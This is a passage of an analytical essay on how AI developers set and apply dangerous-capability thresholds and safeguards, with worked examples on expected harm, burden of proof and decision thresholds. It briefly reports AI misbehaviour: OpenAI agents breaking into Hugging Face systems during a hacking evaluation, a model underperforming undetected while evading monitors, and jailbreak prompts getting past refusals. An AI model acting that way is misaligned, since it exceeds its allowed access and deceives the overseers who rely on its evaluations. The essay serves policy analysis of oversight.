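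Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own thresholds. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which its rules required only for models that had crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because Anthropic could take the precaution without first settling whether the model matched its researchers.

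Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, says that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A developer can still act without a formal threshold, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but outsiders then have no rule to check the decision against.

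Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its "critical capability levels" on how a model could cause severe harm and what capabilities it would need to do so. An alert threshold below each level should give a warning before a model reaches that level. For hacking, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* examines how much a model could cut the cost of a major attack. The company studied several such attacks and had experts estimate the cost of each step, rather than set a score for the model to beat.

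These definitions also matter in law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds.

### Can a model be dangerous without matching experts?

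A rough formula shows why skill is only part of the danger:

> expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose a gang of skilled hackers can attack 20 small companies a month and breaks into 10 of them. A model that attacks 10,000 companies a month and succeeds only 2% of the time breaks into 200. That is 20 times as many companies, even though the model is far worse than the hackers at any single attack.

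Weak models can also be dangerous if they help people who want to do harm but lack the skill. Suppose the hundred people who could make a certain weapon don't want to, while ten people with basic scientific training want to but don't know how. If a model gives each of the ten an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from zero to almost 10%, even though a 1% success rate wouldn't impress an expert.

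A model may do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting a hacking evaluation. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at that time, and it says that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The break-in happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but the break-in suggests that models below that level can need them too.

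How dangerous an expert-level model is depends partly on who can access its abilities. OpenAI offers vetted security defenders a less restricted version of GPT-6 Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one test using requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The underlying model is equally skilled in both cases, but an attacker with a standard account gets much less from it.

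Safeguards like these reduce the danger but don't remove it. In a test with prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such prompts, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would work. OpenAI has other defences, including monitors that can block an answer and staff who can close an account, so the real chance should be lower. But a single failure can cause more damage when the model is more capable.

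The effect of expert-level skill also depends on what else an attacker lacks and how many people already have the skill. A model that matched the best virologists would not provide a laboratory, and a browser exploit is of little use once everyone has installed the update. A model could change a great deal if it matches a skill that only a few dozen people in the world have, but it may change little if thousands of people already sell the same hacking service cheaply. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic's rule on new weapons to refer to scarce specialists, and a general rule about "expert level" would be less useful.

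### Which experts should set the bar?

If a safety rule requires safeguards only once a model matches elite experts, they may come long after the model could do serious harm. Public claims carry the opposite risk, because comparing a model with weak experts makes it seem better than it is.

Suppose a model's score on a hacking test starts at 20% and rises 2.5 points a month with successive versions. The table shows when the model would reach three possible bars.

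| Human bar | Human score | Month in which the model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Median penetration tester | 40% | 8 |
| 80th percentile of penetration testers | 55% | 14 |
| Best specialist in the world | 80% | 24 |

If the model becomes dangerous when it scores 50%, which it does in month 12, then it passes the median tester's score four months beforehand, in time to warn the developer. It reaches the 80th-percentile score two months too late, and the best specialist's score a year too late. The developer doesn't know in advance that the danger begins at 50%, so it has good reason to prefer a threshold that the model will probably reach early.

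Anthropic's thresholds for AI research have moved in the other direction. In 2025 it had one threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level research and another for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The current rule applies if a model could replace the entire research staff or if AI progress has sped up dramatically. A model will probably be able to do an entry-level job long before it can replace everyone, so the current rule is likely to apply later than the 2025 one. Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

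The burden of proof also has to change. Testers who check for non-inferiority start by assuming that the model is worse than the experts. A developer that wants to release a model without safeguards should start by assuming that it has reached the threshold, and look for evidence that it hasn't.

Suppose a model solves 9 of 40 tasks, or 22.5%, and the threshold is 31%. The 95% interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 38%. Because this range includes the threshold, the developer can't claim that the model has reached it or that the model is safely below it. If the developer treated the lack of proof of danger as proof of safety, it would release the model based on a test too small to rule out the danger.

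Another weakness of low scores is that a model can fail on purpose, whereas it can't fake writing a working exploit. When OpenAI's testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it was able to underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these tests were designed to provoke such behaviour, but a developer that relies on a low score still needs to show that the model was trying to do well.

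### How likely does danger have to be?

A developer will rarely be certain whether a model is dangerous, so it needs to decide how much doubt justifies acting. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the developer adds safeguards and the model is safe, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it leaves them out and the model is dangerous, it pays the cost of a miss, M. The expected cost of adding safeguards is (1 − *p*) × F, and the expected cost of leaving them out is *p* × M. Safeguards are therefore worthwhile when

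> *p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose that the tests and the experts' opinions together suggest a 40% chance that the model is dangerous. If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed danger causes a loss of 9, the expected loss is 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 units, without safeguards and 0.6 × 1, or 0.6 units, with them. Adding safeguards is therefore much better, even though the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous and a statement that it had met the threshold would probably be false.

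OpenAI's wording on 7 August, "cannot rule out", fits this situation well. It was enough to justify stricter security, and the company waited for more evidence before announcing that the model met the threshold. But OpenAI didn't publish a probability, so readers couldn't tell whether it thought the chance was 5% or 80%.

The ratio of nine to one is only an illustration. OpenAI's framework covers harms involving thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a dangerous model released without safeguards has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 billion in delays and lost customers, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 9%.

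Safeguards differ in cost, so they shouldn't all have the same probability threshold. The table uses invented costs for three safeguards that a developer could add one after another.

| Measure | Extra cost if the model is safe | Extra loss avoided if it is dangerous | Worth adding above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Restricted access | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| No release at all | 30 | 20 | 60% |

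With a 40% chance of danger, the developer should monitor the model closely and restrict access to it, but could still release it. Withholding it would be worthwhile only if the danger were more likely or the other safeguards were weaker. For example, if restricting access prevented very little harm, withholding the model would prevent much more, so the 60% threshold for withholding it would fall.

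Nobody can calculate these probabilities precisely, but the rule doesn't require much precision. Two advisers who put the chance of danger at 15% and 60% disagree strongly about the model, but they should still agree to restrict access.

### Does early action cost too much?

Safeguards hinder defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI warned that its system might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. A company that can't use the best model may leave a flaw unfixed for an extra month, and an attacker with another model may find it first.

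The decision rule should count harm from delaying defenders as part of the harm of a false alarm. If delays tripled the harm of a false alarm, the probability of danger needed to justify safeguards would rise from 10% to 25%, so a 40% chance would still be enough. The delays would outweigh the case for safeguards only if they were very harmful or the danger was unlikely. Developers can also reduce this harm by giving vetted defenders early access. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra completed all the requests in OpenAI's test for finding, analysing and patching flaws. Small organisations may still find it harder than large ones to qualify for early access.

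Early warnings can also become less informative if developers issue them for every model. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It had good reason to do so. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on one set of capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. With progress that fast, a developer that waited for a model to cross the threshold might have no time to prepare. But the public will learn little from the label High if it covers both models that have met the threshold and models that might. Developers can avoid this by saying which they mean.

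### Can developers be trusted to apply their own rules?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. The people who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release therefore work for a company that earns money by releasing it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites similar conflicts of interest in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

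A developer may want to describe a model as equal to the best hackers in the world when seeking customers, and as safely below every threshold when seeking permission to release it. One check is to compare the two descriptions. If a company advertises expert parity, it should explain why the same results don't require safeguards. It can fairly answer that its human baseline was too small only if the advertisement also mentions this.

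Outside testing helps, but it has limits. Irregular, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute all tested GPT-6 Astra, and four private companies tried to get around its safeguards. The institute had too little time to finish part of its work. The attacks on hardened software succeeded in OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI would have had weaker evidence for the Critical rating if it had relied on Irregular alone. Outside testers need as much time and computing power as the developer, and the right to publish what they find. Otherwise a developer could present a short, unsuccessful test as independent proof of safety.

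Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving its risk report. Its rules make such a review compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. A reviewer's comments may also arrive after customers have started using the model.

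STREAM recommends that developers say in advance which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. They should also report what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed. A developer that has no human baseline should explain why and give some other comparison. These steps don't remove the conflict of interest, but they make it harder for developers to change their criteria without disclosing it after seeing the results.

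### What happens when a model passes a threshold?

Developers can also change the rules. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which OpenAI considered models unsafe to release, and nine months later the company released a Critical model. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The release doesn't necessarily break that rule, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards first and had always expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. But OpenAI sets the standard, and can do so when it already has a model waiting for release.

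Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The third major version, in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations unless other developers do too. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI replies that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep.

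Both have a point. Some revisions are necessary because tests become saturated, which is why OpenAI has retired its older hacking tests. But a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes expensive gives the public little protection. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers replace a test freely if the new one is at least as likely to detect danger, but require outside approval before they weaken a threshold or its safeguards.

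Competition makes release decisions harder. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk won't rise much. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. This reasoning is sound for one release, because withholding a capability that everyone already has achieves little. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them.

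### Thresholds based on harm

Thresholds based on harm stay useful longer than thresholds based on test scores. A model may get full marks on a hacking test within a year, but a large fall in the cost of attacking a hospital will matter however good models become. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to describe specific attacks, including the attacker, the techniques and the likely damage, and to identify the steps at which AI would help most.

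Suppose that an attack on a company's network costs $550,000 in skilled labour.

| Step | Cost without the model | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Writing the exploit | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Moving through the network | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| *Total* | $550,000 | $170,000 |

The model cuts the attacker's total cost by 69%. It may need a hundred attempts where a good exploit writer needs two, but that doesn't matter to the attacker as long as the attempts are cheap. A different model that studied targets as well as the world's best expert, and did it for free, would cut the total by only 9%. A rule based on expert parity would apply to the second model but might miss the first.

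The costs in these estimates come from experts' judgement, which may be wrong, and nobody can check them by running a real attack on a hospital. A human baseline can make them more accurate. If testers paid ten professionals to write the exploit and timed their work, they could replace the guess of $400,000 with a measured cost. For that purpose, the professionals should resemble the people an attacker could hire, who are unlikely to be the best in the world.
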